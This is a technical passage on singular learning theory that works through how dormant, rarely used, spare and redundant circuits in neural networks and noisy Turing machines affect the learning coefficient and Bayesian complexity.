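By the product rule, even a large circuit adds only 1/2 to λ if its result reaches the rest of the network through a single weight and that weight is zero. If the result is instead multiplied by the output of a ReLU unit that is off by a margin on all the training data, λ doesn't rise. The increase depends on the narrowest point at which something can block the circuit, not on the circuit's size.

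Many networks use smooth activation functions, such as swish, x/(1 + e^(−x)), that are never exactly zero for negative inputs. Even a tiny output matters in the limit of infinite data, but not at realistic amounts of data. With a total input of −20, swish outputs about −0.00000004, whose square is around 10⁻¹⁵, so a learner would need something like 10¹⁵ examples before the output mattered. A swish unit whose input stays this far below zero therefore adds practically no complexity.

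*Hadamard Representation* points out that a tanh unit whose total input is always large is dormant, in that its output no longer varies, but still adds a constant to the next layer. This constant need not add to the network's complexity. If the receiving units have biases, those biases can offset changes in the tanh unit's outgoing weights, so each outgoing weight gives one free direction.

Finally, a circuit may be dormant because the training data lack the feature it responds to. If the 100 inputs of a unit vary in only 60 directions across the training set, the data don't constrain the unit's weights along the other 40, whatever its activation function. Bushnaq and colleagues identify such missing variation, in the inputs or in the activations of any later layer, as one of three sources of degeneracy. It lowers the complexity cost of a tanh unit with zero incoming weights from 691 nats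 to 414. It also means that an active, useful unit can respond arbitrarily, without increasing λ, to a feature that never occurs in training.

### Spare hidden units

A network usually has more hidden units than the learned function needs. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a limit on how much these spare units can add to λ. The result covers networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function such as tanh or swish, at the solution where all the spare units' weights are zero. There, the spare units add at most 1/2 for each of their outgoing weights, in line with the calculation for a single unit. Together they may add much less.

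Kurumadani's worked example has one input, four tanh units and one output, and the data come from a single tanh unit plus noise. One unit alone would have two pinned weights and λ = 1. Four units have eight weights, so a parameter count would give λ = 4. If silencing each of the three spare units separately meant pinning one weight per unit, λ would be 5/2. The actual bound is 11/6. The three spare units together therefore add 5/6 to λ, or 11.5 nats at a million examples, compared with 21 nats for separate silencing and 41 for the parameter count.

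The saving arises because tanh units with small incoming weights are all nearly linear, so they all do nearly the same thing. Expanded in powers of the input, the contribution of the spare units is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) · x − ⅓ (a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³ + a₃b₃³) · x³ + …

With a loss tolerance of one in a million, each coefficient has to be within about 0.001 of zero. If the b's can start anywhere between −1 and 1, all three lie within 0.1 of zero in one case in a thousand. Their cubes are then below 0.001, so the cubic term and all later ones are within tolerance almost regardless of the a's. For the coefficient of x to be within tolerance too, the a's have to make the three products cancel to within 0.001, which happens in about one case in a hundred. Altogether, about one setting in 100,000 meets the tolerance, and the natural logarithm of 100,000 is 11.5. For a general tolerance ε, the fraction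 is about ε^(1/2) for the b's and ε^(1/3) for the a's, which multiply to ε^(5/6).

For networks with one input, Kurumadani's bound agrees with exact values from earlier work, so 11/6 is the true local coefficient in this example. Spare units that copy the working unit have an even lower coefficient. In other cases the bound can be too high. For a linear network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden units, 10 outputs and nothing to learn, the bound is 50 and the true coefficient is 37.5. The bound does not cover ReLU units, because they are not smooth, but *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) studies the coefficients of three-layer networks that use them.

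The network's shape determines how much less spare units add to λ together than they would separately. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, making the units nearly linear would require 100 small incoming weights per unit, so constraining the 10 outgoing weights instead adds less to λ. Kurumadani's bound is then the full 5 per spare unit for any realistic number of units. A thousand spare tanh units of this shape could add up to 5,000 to λ, or 69,000 nats, while a thousand ReLU units that are off by a margin would add nothing.

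### Why free does not mean likely

A network is not likely to contain an elaborate dormant circuit just because such a circuit adds no complexity. When weights have no effect on the loss, the data do not constrain them, so their posterior distribution is the same as their prior. The posterior therefore spreads over all the values these weights could take, and nearly all of these settings are arbitrary, disconnected weights that form no working circuit.

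Suppose a particular dormant circuit has 50 weights and works only if each of them lies in the right 1% of its range. The share of settings that form this circuit is 0.01^50, or 10^(−100). The circuit therefore adds 50 · ln 100, or about 230 nats (332 bits), of complexity.

The dormant circuit adds a fixed 230 nats of complexity, regardless of the number of examples, n. An active circuit with 50 pinned weights adds 25 · log n. At 10,000 examples that is also 230 nats, because the data then pin each weight to within about 1%. It rises to 345 nats at a million examples and 518 at a billion. With enough data, a dormant circuit adds less complexity than an active one of the same size, but the amount it adds doesn't shrink to zero.

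The one-off cost does not appear in the formula F ≈ nL + λ log n, which drops all terms that stay constant as n grows. But it matters when comparing a network that contains a working dormant circuit with one that has random weights in the same place. Both have the same loss on the training data and the same λ, so the leading terms cancel and the odds stay at e^(−230) however much data of the same kind is added.

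The figure of 230 nats is based on made-up numbers, and the complexity cost could easily be much lower. If each of the 50 weights only needs the right sign, the cost is 50 · ln 2, or about 35 nats. The circuit may also fit in many places. If it needs five units and the layer has 10,000 spare ones, there are about 10^20 ways to fill the five roles, which reduces the cost by about 46 nats. If many different circuits would have the same effect on some unusual input, the cost of getting that effect is lower than the cost of any single circuit.

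A ReLU unit that is off by a margin also has a one-off cost, because its bias must be negative enough. This cost is constant if the inputs are bounded, but can grow with the number of examples if they aren't. Suppose the weighted input b·x follows a standard normal distribution across examples, and so does the prior for the bias. The unit is off on all n examples only if minus the bias is larger than every value of b·x. These n + 1 numbers are draws from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability is 1/(n + 1) and the cost is about log n, or 13.8 nats at a million examples. This is the same as the cost of two pinned weights, and far less than the 69 nats for ten zero outgoing weights.

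All of this concerns a Bayesian learner. Gradient descent with weight decay may treat free weights quite differently, because weight decay shrinks weights whether or not they affect the output.

### Garbage bits, and a bound that covers all inputs

Programs can have spare bits that, like free weights, can take any value without affecting the computation. *From SLT to AIT*, a September 2025 essay by Lucius Bushnaq at the AI company Goodfire, calls them "garbage bits". The essay compares Bayesian learning on neural networks with algorithmic information theory, which studies how long a program has to be to produce given data.

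A dormant routine is one possible setting of the garbage bits. In the earlier example, the rule needs 60 bits of a 100-bit program, which leaves 40 spare. If a particular dormant routine takes up 30 of those, then 2^10 of the 2^40 programs for the rule contain it in a given place. The probability of drawing the rule at random is 2^(−60), or 2^(−90) with the routine included. Describing the rule alone takes 60 bits, and describing it with the routine takes 90. These lengths match the volumes exactly, which removes the apparent conflict between simplicity as short description and simplicity as large volume.

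In a neural network, unused parameters are harder to isolate than garbage bits. In *Proof idea*, an earlier sketch, Bushnaq tries to show that some networks can imitate a universal computer, with the program stored in ReLU units. When the program is short, large negative biases switch the unneeded units off. The other weights of these units then have slightly less than complete freedom, because they can't vary so far that they outweigh the bias and switch the unit back on. Bushnaq reports that it is surprisingly difficult to design a network in which unused parameters cannot interfere at any value. In the design he describes in the sketch's comments, the limit on the description cost is the program's length multiplied by a factor that grows with the network's width. At a width of 1,000, the factor is about 2,500 per bit of parameter precision.

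Daniel Murfet raised a different objection in the comments on *Proof idea*. In a model with continuous parameters, the choice of prior affects only the terms that are constant in n, and Murfet saw no clear reason to care more about those terms than about the larger λ log n term. This seems right as a general point about learning. Dormant circuits are an exception because the larger terms are equal, so the comparison depends on the constant terms.

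Goodfire's essay goes on to derive a limit on prediction error that does include the cost of dormant behavior. Choose any reference network w* and any tolerance ε. For a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over parameters, the total expected error on n examples, in bits, satisfies

error of the learner ≤ error of w* + nε + D(w*, ε).

Here D is a description cost. It is the base-2 logarithm of the volume of the whole parameter space divided by the volume of the parameter settings whose predicted log-probabilities are within ε of those of w* on every possible input.

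The learning coefficient, by contrast, comes from a volume of settings that agree with the target on average over the training distribution. If a circuit responds only to inputs outside that distribution, its weights can vary freely in the calculation of λ, but D still constrains them. Suppose the circuit with 50 weights reproduces the behavior of w* only if each weight lies in the right 1% of its range. D then includes 332 bits for the circuit, even if no training example activates it.

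The comparison covers all inputs because the bound has to hold when the data change. Goodfire's bound does not assume, as the usual theory does, that every example comes independently from the same distribution, so it still applies if a classifier trained on outdoor photographs starts to receive indoor ones. A learner that has never seen an input of the new kind has no information about how w* responds to it, and the 332 bits allow for the errors the learner may make on such inputs until it finds out.

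The description cost covers any definite behavior on unfamiliar inputs, whether or not it serves a purpose. A network with random spare weights produces particular outputs on inputs outside its training data, and matching those outputs exactly may take just as many bits. The cost also depends on which inputs count as possible. According to the essay, if an image classifier will never receive images above a certain brightness, leaving such images out of the comparison gives a tighter bound. A circuit that only those images activate would then add nothing to the description cost again.

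The bound is an upper limit on error. It doesn't determine which networks the posterior favors, so it can't rule out that a Bayesian learner ends up with a dormant circuit. The essay also leaves open whether the sampling methods researchers use to estimate λ could measure the all-inputs cost, and how much larger that cost is than the ordinary one in real networks.

### Unused code in a noisy Turing machine

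It is hard to list every part of a neural network's computation and check what it does, but this is possible for a very small program. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) work out the geometry of the loss around a simple Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The machine's code is a table with a rule for each combination of current state and current symbol. Each rule gives the symbol to write, the state to enter and the direction to move.

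Such a table is discrete, and learning coefficients need continuous parameters. Murfet and Troiani therefore replace each entry in the table with a probability distribution over the possible entries, and a simulator that runs the machine draws a fresh sample every time it needs the entry. The coordinates of the parameter space are the error probabilities, such as the probability that the simulator reads "move left" where the code has "stay". An ordinary machine is the point where they are all zero. With 3 symbols and 2 states, there are 6 rules with 5 possible errors each, which makes 30 coordinates.

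The excess loss near a correct machine behaves like

H(w) = average over inputs of (probability of a wrong output)².

Murfet and Troiani show that H lies between two constant multiples of the excess loss, so the two have the same λ. They also express the second derivatives of H in terms of A_i(x), the number of ways a single error of type i makes the output wrong on input x. The second derivative with respect to coordinates i and j is twice the average of A_i(x) · A_j(x). If no single error of type i changes the output, H has no curvature along coordinate i.

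In this setting, unused code lowers λ for much the same reason as unused weights do. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) used an earlier version of the construction to relate λ to a program's length, measured as the number of symbols it uses times the number of states it uses. Suppose the table has room for 10 symbols and 10 states, which gives 100 rules with 20 possible errors each, or 2,000 coordinates. A machine that uses only 3 symbols and 2 states needs 6 of the rules. If errors in those 6 rules are rare enough, the simulator almost never reads the other 94, so their entries can be anything. λ is therefore at most 120/2 = 60, whereas counting all the coordinates would give 2,000/2 = 1,000.

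Murfet and Troiani study one example in detail, a machine called detectA that has to accept a string of A's and B's if it contains an A. The machine starts in the state "reject" and moves right as long as it reads B. When it reads A, it enters the state "accept" and stays where it is. They run the machine for two steps on each of the six inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB.

For 24 of the 30 coordinates, no single error changes the output on any of the six inputs. Ten of the 24 belong to the program's dormant code, the two rules for reading a blank or a B in the "accept" state, which the machine never uses in normal operation. The other 14 belong to rules the machine does use, but concern details that don't affect the output. For instance, the machine accepts the string once it has found an A, so the symbol it leaves on the tape doesn't matter. Of the six errors that can change the output, four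 are about which state to enter and two are about whether the machine moves right when it reads a B.

The 24 coordinates still add to the complexity, because the result covers only single errors, and two errors together can change the output. For example, on the input A, the machine should leave the A in place and enter the "accept" state in the first step. Suppose the simulator mistakenly writes a B over the A. The machine is now in the "accept" state and reads a B, a combination that never occurs in normal operation. The dormant rule for that combination then applies, and if the simulator misreads that rule too, the machine returns to "reject" and gives the wrong answer.

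The probability of this failure is the product of two error probabilities, so it adds a term like w₁²w₂² to the loss. As in the crossing-lines example, this term doesn't show up in the second derivatives. Murfet and Troiani prove, as a case of a general result about error correction, that λ is at most 6 if only the 24 coordinates can vary. That averages at most 1/4 per coordinate, half of what an ordinary pinned parameter adds. At a million examples, the 24 coordinates would add at most 83 nats of complexity, compared with 166 if all of them were pinned.

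A similar argument gives an upper bound on λ for the whole machine. If the six critical error probabilities stay below about √ε and the other 24 below about ε^(1/4), the probability of a wrong output is of order √ε and the loss is within tolerance. These settings have a volume of order ε^(3+6), so λ is at most 9, compared with 15 if every coordinate mattered on its own.

A switched-off ReLU unit has a margin, so a small change in the weights cannot turn it on, and its other weights add no complexity however they vary. The noisy Turing machine has no such margin, because any error probability above zero sometimes sends it to a rule that it would otherwise never use. Dormant code therefore avoids adding complexity only to the extent that the code around it is reliable.

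It is uncertain how far this carries over to neural networks, since the geometry depends on how one introduces the noise. Murfet and Troiani point out that a different simulator would give a different result for the same machine. A simulator could even recognize part of a program and look up its answer in a stored table, so that errors in that part would have no effect. The test was also very small, with two steps on six short strings, and further errors might change the output on longer strings with more steps.

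### Code for separate kinds of input

Dormant circuits often sit behind a check and run only if the input passes it. Murfet and Troiani describe the general pattern, in which a machine first classifies its input into one of two groups, then uses a different set of rules for each group. An error in one set of rules cannot affect the output on inputs from the other group. For any pair of errors, one from each set, the product A_i(x) · A_j(x) is therefore zero on every input, and so is the corresponding second derivative of H. In the matrix of second derivatives, the two sets of rules form separate blocks with zeros between them. To second order, the losses from the two sets add without a cross term, as they do for two parts of a neural network that never affect the output on the same input.

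If inputs from the second group never occur in training, the rules for that group are dormant and no longer contribute to the second derivatives. The rules that classify inputs still run on every training input. If a classification error would send an ordinary input to the wrong set of rules and produce a wrong output, it lowers the fit to the training data, so its probability has to stay near zero. A machine without the second set of rules would not need the classification. The dormant branch itself may add almost nothing to λ, but the classification it requires adds 1/2 for every such error.

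In a neural network, the check may add as little complexity as the branch. If the check is a ReLU unit that is off by a margin on every training input, its weights can also vary slightly without affecting the output on those inputs, and the only complexity left is the one-off amount needed to set up the check and the circuit correctly. If the check instead depends on a more elaborate computation that affects the output in training, or that sometimes comes close to switching the circuit on, some of its weights will be constrained. If inputs from the second group do occur in training, however rarely, the block of second derivatives for their rules is nonzero and proportional to their frequency.

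## What does a rarely used circuit cost?

The learning coefficient λ doesn't reflect how rarely a circuit is used, because it describes the limit of infinite data. In that limit, even a circuit that handles one training example in a million runs infinitely often, so each of its pinned parameters adds the full 1/2 to λ, as if every input used it. The parameters of a circuit that never runs can add nothing. λ therefore jumps as soon as the circuit's frequency of use rises above zero, whereas with a finite training set the complexity it adds rises gradually.

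### The cost in a finite training set

Suppose a parameter affects the output on a fraction p of inputs, and on those inputs an error of w in the parameter raises the loss by w². Averaged over all inputs, the excess loss is pw². After n examples, the posterior multiplies each setting's prior probability by e^(−npw²). If the prior spreads the parameter evenly between −1 and 1, the evidence shrinks by the factor

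½ ∫ e^(−npw²) dw ≈ ½ √(π/(np)),

where the integral runs from −1 to 1 and the approximation holds once np is well above 1. Minus the logarithm of this factor is the cost:

cost ≈ ½ log(np) + 0.12.

This is the usual ½ log n with n replaced by np, the expected number of training examples that use the parameter. When np is well below 1, the exponential is close to 1 for every w, and the complexity cost is about np/3.

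With a billion examples and p at one in a million, np is 1,000. The rarely used parameter then adds ½ log(1,000), or about 3.5 nats, to the complexity, compared with 10.4 for a parameter that every input uses. The difference of 6.9 nats is ½ log(1/p). It doesn't depend on n, so λ doesn't include it, even though it is two-thirds of the 10.4 nats. It would take about 10^60 examples for the rare parameter to add 90% as much complexity as the common one.

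The number of uses is random, so when np = 1, about 37% of training sets contain no example that uses the parameter. Some parameters also need more precision than others. If an error of w adds sw² to the loss on each use, the complexity cost becomes roughly ½ log(nps), so a rarely used parameter can add as much complexity as a commonly used one if it is sensitive enough.

### What the circuit has to save

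A Bayesian learner favors a rare circuit only if the loss it saves over its np uses exceeds its cost. The saving grows in proportion to np and the cost only with its logarithm. For a circuit with 50 pinned parameters and a billion training examples, the figures are as follows, including the constant of 0.12 per parameter:

| Expected uses (np) | Frequency of use | Cost of the circuit | Saving per use needed to break even |
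|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 64 nats | 6.4 nats |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 121 nats | 1.2 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 179 nats | 0.18 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 236 nats | 0.024 nats |

At 1,000 uses, the circuit offsets its added complexity if it makes the correct answer about 1.2 times as probable whenever it runs. At 10 uses, it would have to make the answer about 600 times as probable. So a circuit adds less complexity when it is rarely used, but its benefit falls much faster.

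A circuit that saves one nat per use breaks even at about 130 uses. At that point it lowers the average loss by about 0.00000013 nats per example, which is too little to notice on a training curve. If the circuit needs each weight in the right 1% of its range, s is about 10,000 and the break-even point rises to about 385 uses, because the savings must also offset the one-off complexity cost of 230 nats that such a circuit has even when dormant.

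### A parameter that matters in two ways

A parameter may affect the output strongly on a few inputs and weakly on the rest. Suppose an error of w in the parameter changes the output by w on a fraction p of inputs and by w² on the others. With squared error, the excess loss is close to pw² + w⁴. This is the earlier toy loss from Bushnaq and colleagues, c²w² + w⁴, with c = √p.

Its crossover comes at a loss of order c⁴ because the two terms are equal at w = c, where each of them is c⁴. If w is the largest setting within the tolerance ε, differentiating the volume gives

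λ(ε) = (c² + w²) / (2c² + 4w²).

As the tolerance shrinks, this rises from 1/4 to 1/2, passing 1/3 at w = c.

Bushnaq and colleagues give the crossover as c^(1/4), which doesn't match this algebra. For c = 0.1, their formula gives 0.56, but the correct value is on the order of 0.0001. The quartic term still dominates at a tolerance of 0.01, which is far below their value and far above the correct one. They also give the small-tolerance volume as 2√ε/c², but it should be 2√ε/c. Neither error affects the two limiting values of λ(ε) or their general point.

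When p is one in a million, c is 0.001 and the crossover is at a tolerance of about 10^(−12), or a trillion examples. With a billion examples, the weak effect on common inputs already confines w to within about 0.006 of its best value, while the rare inputs alone would confine it only to within about 0.03. The parameter adds 5.3 nats of complexity, of which its rare use accounts for about 0.01 nats. If a rare circuit reuses parameters that common inputs already constrain, that reuse can add almost no complexity.

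### Circuit efficiency

Dmitry Vaintrob, who writes about singular learning theory, builds a broader account of learning on this trade-off. *The generalization phase diagram* (Vaintrob, 2025) treats a program as a collection of circuits, each with a complexity and an importance, which is how many cases it covers. An efficient circuit covers many cases with little complexity. A follow-up post, *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, defines efficiency as the reduction in log error per unit of complexity, and its inverse acts as a learning coefficient.

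In French, for example, one rule conjugates a whole class of regular verbs, while each irregular verb needs its own entry. Learning an entry is closer to memorization than learning the rule is, but comparing training loss with test loss won't reveal this because irregular verbs appear in both the training and test text. Vaintrob therefore places circuits on a spectrum from memorization to generalization, ordered by efficiency.

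A circuit that memorizes one training example is at the bottom of the useful range. For a yes-or-no label, storing it takes one bit, or 0.69 nats, and lowers the average loss by 0.69/n, so the circuit's efficiency is 1/n. A circuit that exactly breaks even in the calculation above has the same efficiency. In this picture, a rare circuit is worth learning if it is more efficient than memorizing the examples it handles. The 50-parameter circuit, which saves one nat on each of its 1,000 uses, is between five and six times as efficient as memorization.

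*The generalization phase diagram* describes an artificial task in which a program must flag ten-letter strings that begin with certain prefixes. The alphabet has 100 letters, and there is one such prefix of length one, 100 of length two, 10,000 of length three, and so on. Each group covers 1% of all strings but takes 100 times as much memory as the previous one. A learner with a billion strings would see each four-letter prefix about ten times and each five-letter prefix about 0.1 times on average. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it should learn the prefixes of up to four letters and do no better on longer ones than if it memorized individual strings.

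Natural language probably has no such neat steps. Vaintrob expects the number of exceptions to follow a power law, as word frequencies do. If the r-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to 1/r, doubling the data roughly doubles the number of patterns that are used at least a given number of times. A network trained on more data would then keep gaining rare circuits, with no obvious stopping point.

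Efficiency predicts which circuits a Bayesian learner keeps, but not the order in which gradient descent finds them. *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons* argues that training tends to find simple circuits first, even inefficient ones. In a network that learns addition modulo a prime q, a circuit that memorizes one of the q² sums has an efficiency of about 1/q². A general circuit helps on every input but has a complexity of about q, so its efficiency is about 1/q. The post predicts that the memorizing circuits appear first in training and that adding noise to the finished network removes them first. It reports that Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery found this pattern in experiments, with learning coefficients close to the predicted ones.

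A trained network may lack a rarely used circuit even if the circuit's benefit would outweigh its complexity cost, especially if the circuit is complicated. The same post points to tasks where two patterns are equally efficient but one takes far longer to learn because no simpler pattern leads up to it.

An older definition of efficiency has more experimental support, though it measures something else. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits (the scores a network turns into probabilities) from small weights. They use this to explain grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and much later begins to generalize. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the dataset grows, while a general one doesn't, so there should be a critical dataset size above which weight decay favors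 the general circuit. As this predicts, a network that had learned to generalize went back to memorizing when they trained it further on a small enough dataset.

By the same reasoning, a rule that applies to a fraction p of the data should need about 1/p times as many examples in total to reach its critical size. But Varma and colleagues didn't test rules of different frequencies, and a circuit with small weights doesn't necessarily have a low λ.

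### Choosing the tolerance

The natural tolerance for a Bayesian learner with n examples is about 1/n. Someone studying a trained network has no such default, and Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of cutoff "still an open problem." Later work has clarified what depends on the choice but has not settled it.

Even a strict tolerance on average loss can hide rare circuits. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* measures the volume around a small language model, Pythia 31M, at a tolerance of 0.01 nats. Suppose a circuit handles one input in a million, and removing it raises the loss on each such input by 10 nats. The average loss then rises by 0.00001 nats, a thousandth of the tolerance, so the circuit's weights count as free to vary. The paper argues for studying volume over the full range of tolerances, not just its scaling exponent near zero tolerance.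 Compression has the same problem. Urdshals and colleagues round a network's parameters as coarsely as a fixed loss tolerance allows, which could wipe out a rare circuit while staying within the limit.

Most methods for estimating λ set the tolerance indirectly, through a temperature. They sample parameters near the solution with probability proportional to e^(−nβL), where β is the inverse temperature, so nβ takes the place of the number of examples. In theory, a suitable choice is β = 1/log n, which gives nβ of about 48 million for a billion examples. A circuit used on one in a million examples would then count as used 48 times. But researchers often choose much lower values because sampling works better with them. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) give nβ = 10 for experiments on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. At that setting, the same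 circuit counts as used 0.00001 times and adds practically nothing to the estimate.

Chen and Murfet prove a more general version of this. Under certain assumptions, estimates of λ can't be used to distinguish the real data from a simplified version that leaves out the weakest patterns, and raising β makes the estimates sensitive to rarer word pairs. The assumptions may be too strong for real networks. With their settings, one assumption requires the loss to have a curvature below 30 in every direction, but they cite a measured curvature of 150 in a small image classifier. They note that researchers have barely studied how β affects estimates for language models.

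The definition of the loss can also make an estimate of λ depend on how often a circuit is used. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses a loss that counts only predictions of closing brackets but divides by the number of all positions in the text. The paper notes that the scale therefore includes the frequency of closing brackets. It uses nβ = 1.77, so if a tenth of positions were closing brackets, the effective number of uses would be about 0.18. Dividing by the number of closing brackets would remove this effect, but the estimate would no longer reflect how much the circuit matters to the whole loss.

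One way to avoid choosing a single tolerance is to measure at many. *memorization generalization in practice*, another of Vaintrob's posts, proposes varying the temperature and plotting the estimated λ. The plot should have flat stretches, each for a group of equally efficient circuits, separated by jumps. A reader objected that changing the temperature only multiplies the loss by a constant, which leaves λ unchanged. This is correct in the limit of zero tolerance, but at a finite tolerance, multiplying the toy loss by a constant shifts the point where its quadratic term starts to dominate, so the estimate changes.

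Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows that the reading depends on the size of the neighborhood around the solution as well as on temperature. If training hasn't reached a minimum, even a loss with a constant slope and no curvature gives a nonzero value that grows with the neighborhood. Cai therefore repeated measurements on small image classifiers at four neighborhood sizes, and found the same fall and later rise during training in 19 of 20 cases.

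*Measuring Dead Directions* instead chooses the range from the measurements. Its method moves away from a trained solution along one direction and fits a power law to how the network's sensitivity changes. If the direction is slightly wrong, a small lower-order component dominates close to the solution, as the quadratic term does in the toy loss. The method keeps the range of distances where a single power law fits best and treats the small component as contamination. This is reasonable when the component comes from an imprecise direction, but a rarely used circuit could produce the same pattern, and the method would then discard the evidence for it.

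## Are duplicate and backup circuits free, or even favoured?

A redundant circuit does the same job as another part of the network, or can take over if that part fails. Redundancy could raise the network's complexity, because each copy has its own parameters. It could also lower the complexity, because the data constrain each copy less tightly if the network still works when one copy fails. Which effect is larger depends on how the network combines the copies.

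### Copies with one parameter each

Suppose a task needs an output of strength 1. A single part that supplies strength a has an excess loss of (a − 1)² and λ = 1/2. If two parts add their outputs, the excess loss is (a₁ + a₂ − 1)². This is zero along a whole line, since one part can supply more when the other supplies less, so the second parameter adds a free direction and λ stays at 1/2. The second part adds only 0.7 nats of complexity, however many examples there are, because a smaller fraction of settings work. If each strength can start anywhere between 0 and 2, one setting in 1,000 keeps the excess loss within one in a million for the single part, and one in 2,000 does for the pair.

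Sharing a job in this way gives no protection. If each part supplies half of the output and one fails, that half is lost. Suppose instead that the first part supplies a, and the second is a backup that can detect how much is still missing and supplies a fraction b of it. The output is then a + b(1 − a), which falls short of 1 by (1 − a)(1 − b). If δ₁ = 1 − a and δ₂ = 1 − b, the loss is δ₁²δ₂². The loss is roughly the same if two copies fail independently with probabilities δ₁ and δ₂ and the answer is wrong only when both fail.

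This is the crossing-lines loss again, so λ is 1/2, the same as for one part alone. The multiplicity is 2, which adds a bonus of log log n, or 2.6 nats at a million examples. If δ₁ and δ₂ can each take any value between 0 and 1, about 0.8% of settings meet a tolerance of one in a million, compared with 0.1% if the second part could not compensate for the first. Both parts are at least 90% effective in about 42% of the settings that meet the tolerance. If the second part never mattered, it would be that effective in only 10% of them. So in this example a Bayesian learner favors a working backup, even though the backup never improves the training loss.

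A majority vote of three copies is wrong when any two of them fail, which happens with probability of about δ₁δ₂ + δ₁δ₃ + δ₂δ₃. The loss is the square of this probability, so it stays within a tolerance of ε if each δ is below about ε^(1/4). The volume is therefore of order ε^(3/4), and λ = 3/4. Each copy adds 1/4 to λ, half as much as an unprotected copy would, but the total is still higher than the 1/2 for one unprotected copy.

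| Arrangement | λ | λ per copy | Share of settings within 10⁻⁶ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.001 | 6.9 nats |
| Two copies that add their outputs | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.0005 | 7.6 nats |
| One copy and a backup | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.0079 | 4.8 nats |
| One copy and two backups | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.032 | 3.4 nats |
| Majority vote of three | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.000066 | 9.6 nats |

The vote adds more complexity than the backups because it needs two working copies. With backups, one working copy is enough, and the weights of the others can take any value.

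### Larger copies

These figures leave out the complexity of specifying the second copy, which is about 230 nats if each copy needs 50 weights in the right 1% of their range, like the dormant circuit in the earlier example. The bonus for having a backup is larger than before, because all 50 weights of each copy gain some slack, but it is still only about 6 nats at a tolerance of one in a million. The posterior would therefore mostly contain networks with one working copy and random weights in place of the other. An elaborate backup becomes likely only if its weights are already in place for some other reason, such as serving another function.

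Copies that add their outputs also raise λ once they have weights inside them. A single tanh unit, a · tanh(bx), has λ = 1. If two such units jointly produce the same output, you can raise one b and lower the other so that the effects nearly cancel. The output still changes in proportion to the square of the shift in b, so the loss grows with the fourth power of the shift and the second unit adds 1/4 to λ. A spare tanh unit whose weights are all zero adds more, 1/2.

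For larger circuits the order reverses. A circuit with 50 inner weights and one outgoing weight, all pinned, has a λ of 51/2. An active duplicate can add up to 50/4, or 173 nats at a million examples, because the loss may be quartic in each of its inner weights. A duplicate whose outgoing weight is zero adds only 1/2, or 7 nats, so a Bayesian learner would prefer to silence the second circuit. An exact duplicate is free only if its parameters affect the output linearly, as in the example with a₁ and a₂.

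### Robustness as a kind of simplicity

Murfet's essay *Simple versus Short* (2024) uses a noisy Turing machine of the kind described earlier to argue that robustness lowers the complexity of programs. Let δ be the probability of misreading one particular symbol. If a single misreading is enough to make the answer wrong, the probability of a wrong answer is proportional to δ and the loss is proportional to δ², so the symbol adds the usual 1/2 to λ.

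Now suppose the program still gives the right answer after up to s misreadings of that symbol. The essay proves that every term in the loss up to δ^(s+1) is then zero, so the symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2). This bound is 1/3 for s = 1 and 1/5 for s = 3. Two codes of the same length that fit the data equally well can therefore have different posterior probabilities if only one of them corrects errors, so simplicity in the essay's sense "includes robustness to errors."

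The true saving is larger than this bound suggests. A wrong answer takes at least s + 1 misreadings, so its probability is of order δ^(s+1) or smaller. The loss behaves like the square of that probability, so its lowest-order term in δ has degree at least 2s + 2, and the symbol adds at most 1/(2s + 2). For s = 1 this maximum is 1/4, the same as for each copy in the majority vote.

Murfet and Troiani later proved a version of this for many symbols at once. Suppose a code has d possible errors, and no combination of up to C of them changes the output. Then

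λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)).

Any wrong answer requires at least C + 1 errors, so the loss has no terms below degree 2(C + 1). The loss is therefore within the tolerance ε if every error probability stays below about ε^(1/(2(C+1))). There are d of these probabilities, so the volume within tolerance is at least of order ε^(d/(2(C+1))). When C = 0, the exponent is the ordinary d/2. The exponent is exact for the backup (d = 2, C = 1) and the majority vote (d = 3, C = 1).

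In the September 2026 version, the theorem applies only to a chosen set of allowed errors, with all other error probabilities held at zero. This restriction matters because some errors cannot be corrected. For example, if the simulator misreads the next state in the final step of a run, the program has no later step to repair the damage. For the same reason, the earlier bound of 6 for the detectA machine covers only the 24 errors that cannot change the output on their own.

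### When protection is worth its length

Much of the disagreement about whether learning favors redundancy comes from confusing two comparisons. The first is between codes of the same length, where the theorem's bound is smaller for the protected code. The second is between a short unprotected code and a longer protected one. In that case, protection against C errors reduces the bound only if it lengthens the code by less than a factor of C + 1.

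Simple copying doesn't meet this condition. To outvote C bad copies you need 2C + 1 copies, so three copies protect against one error and five against two. Per parameter of the original code, the bound on λ is 1/2 for one copy, 3/4 for three and 5/6 for five, and it approaches 1 as you add more. With backups, C + 1 copies are enough, because one good copy can replace all the others. C + 1 is the break-even factor, so λ stayed at 1/2 for the backups in the table.

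More efficient codes can do better. The Hamming code stores four bits in seven and corrects any single error. Four unprotected bits would add 4/2 = 2 to λ, while the seven protected ones add 7/4. The difference amounts to 3.5 nats at a million examples, and it grows for longer blocks. For example, 26 unprotected bits would add 13, but the 31 bits of their Hamming code add only 7.75. This assumes that the decoder, which finds and corrects the error, never fails and adds nothing to λ.

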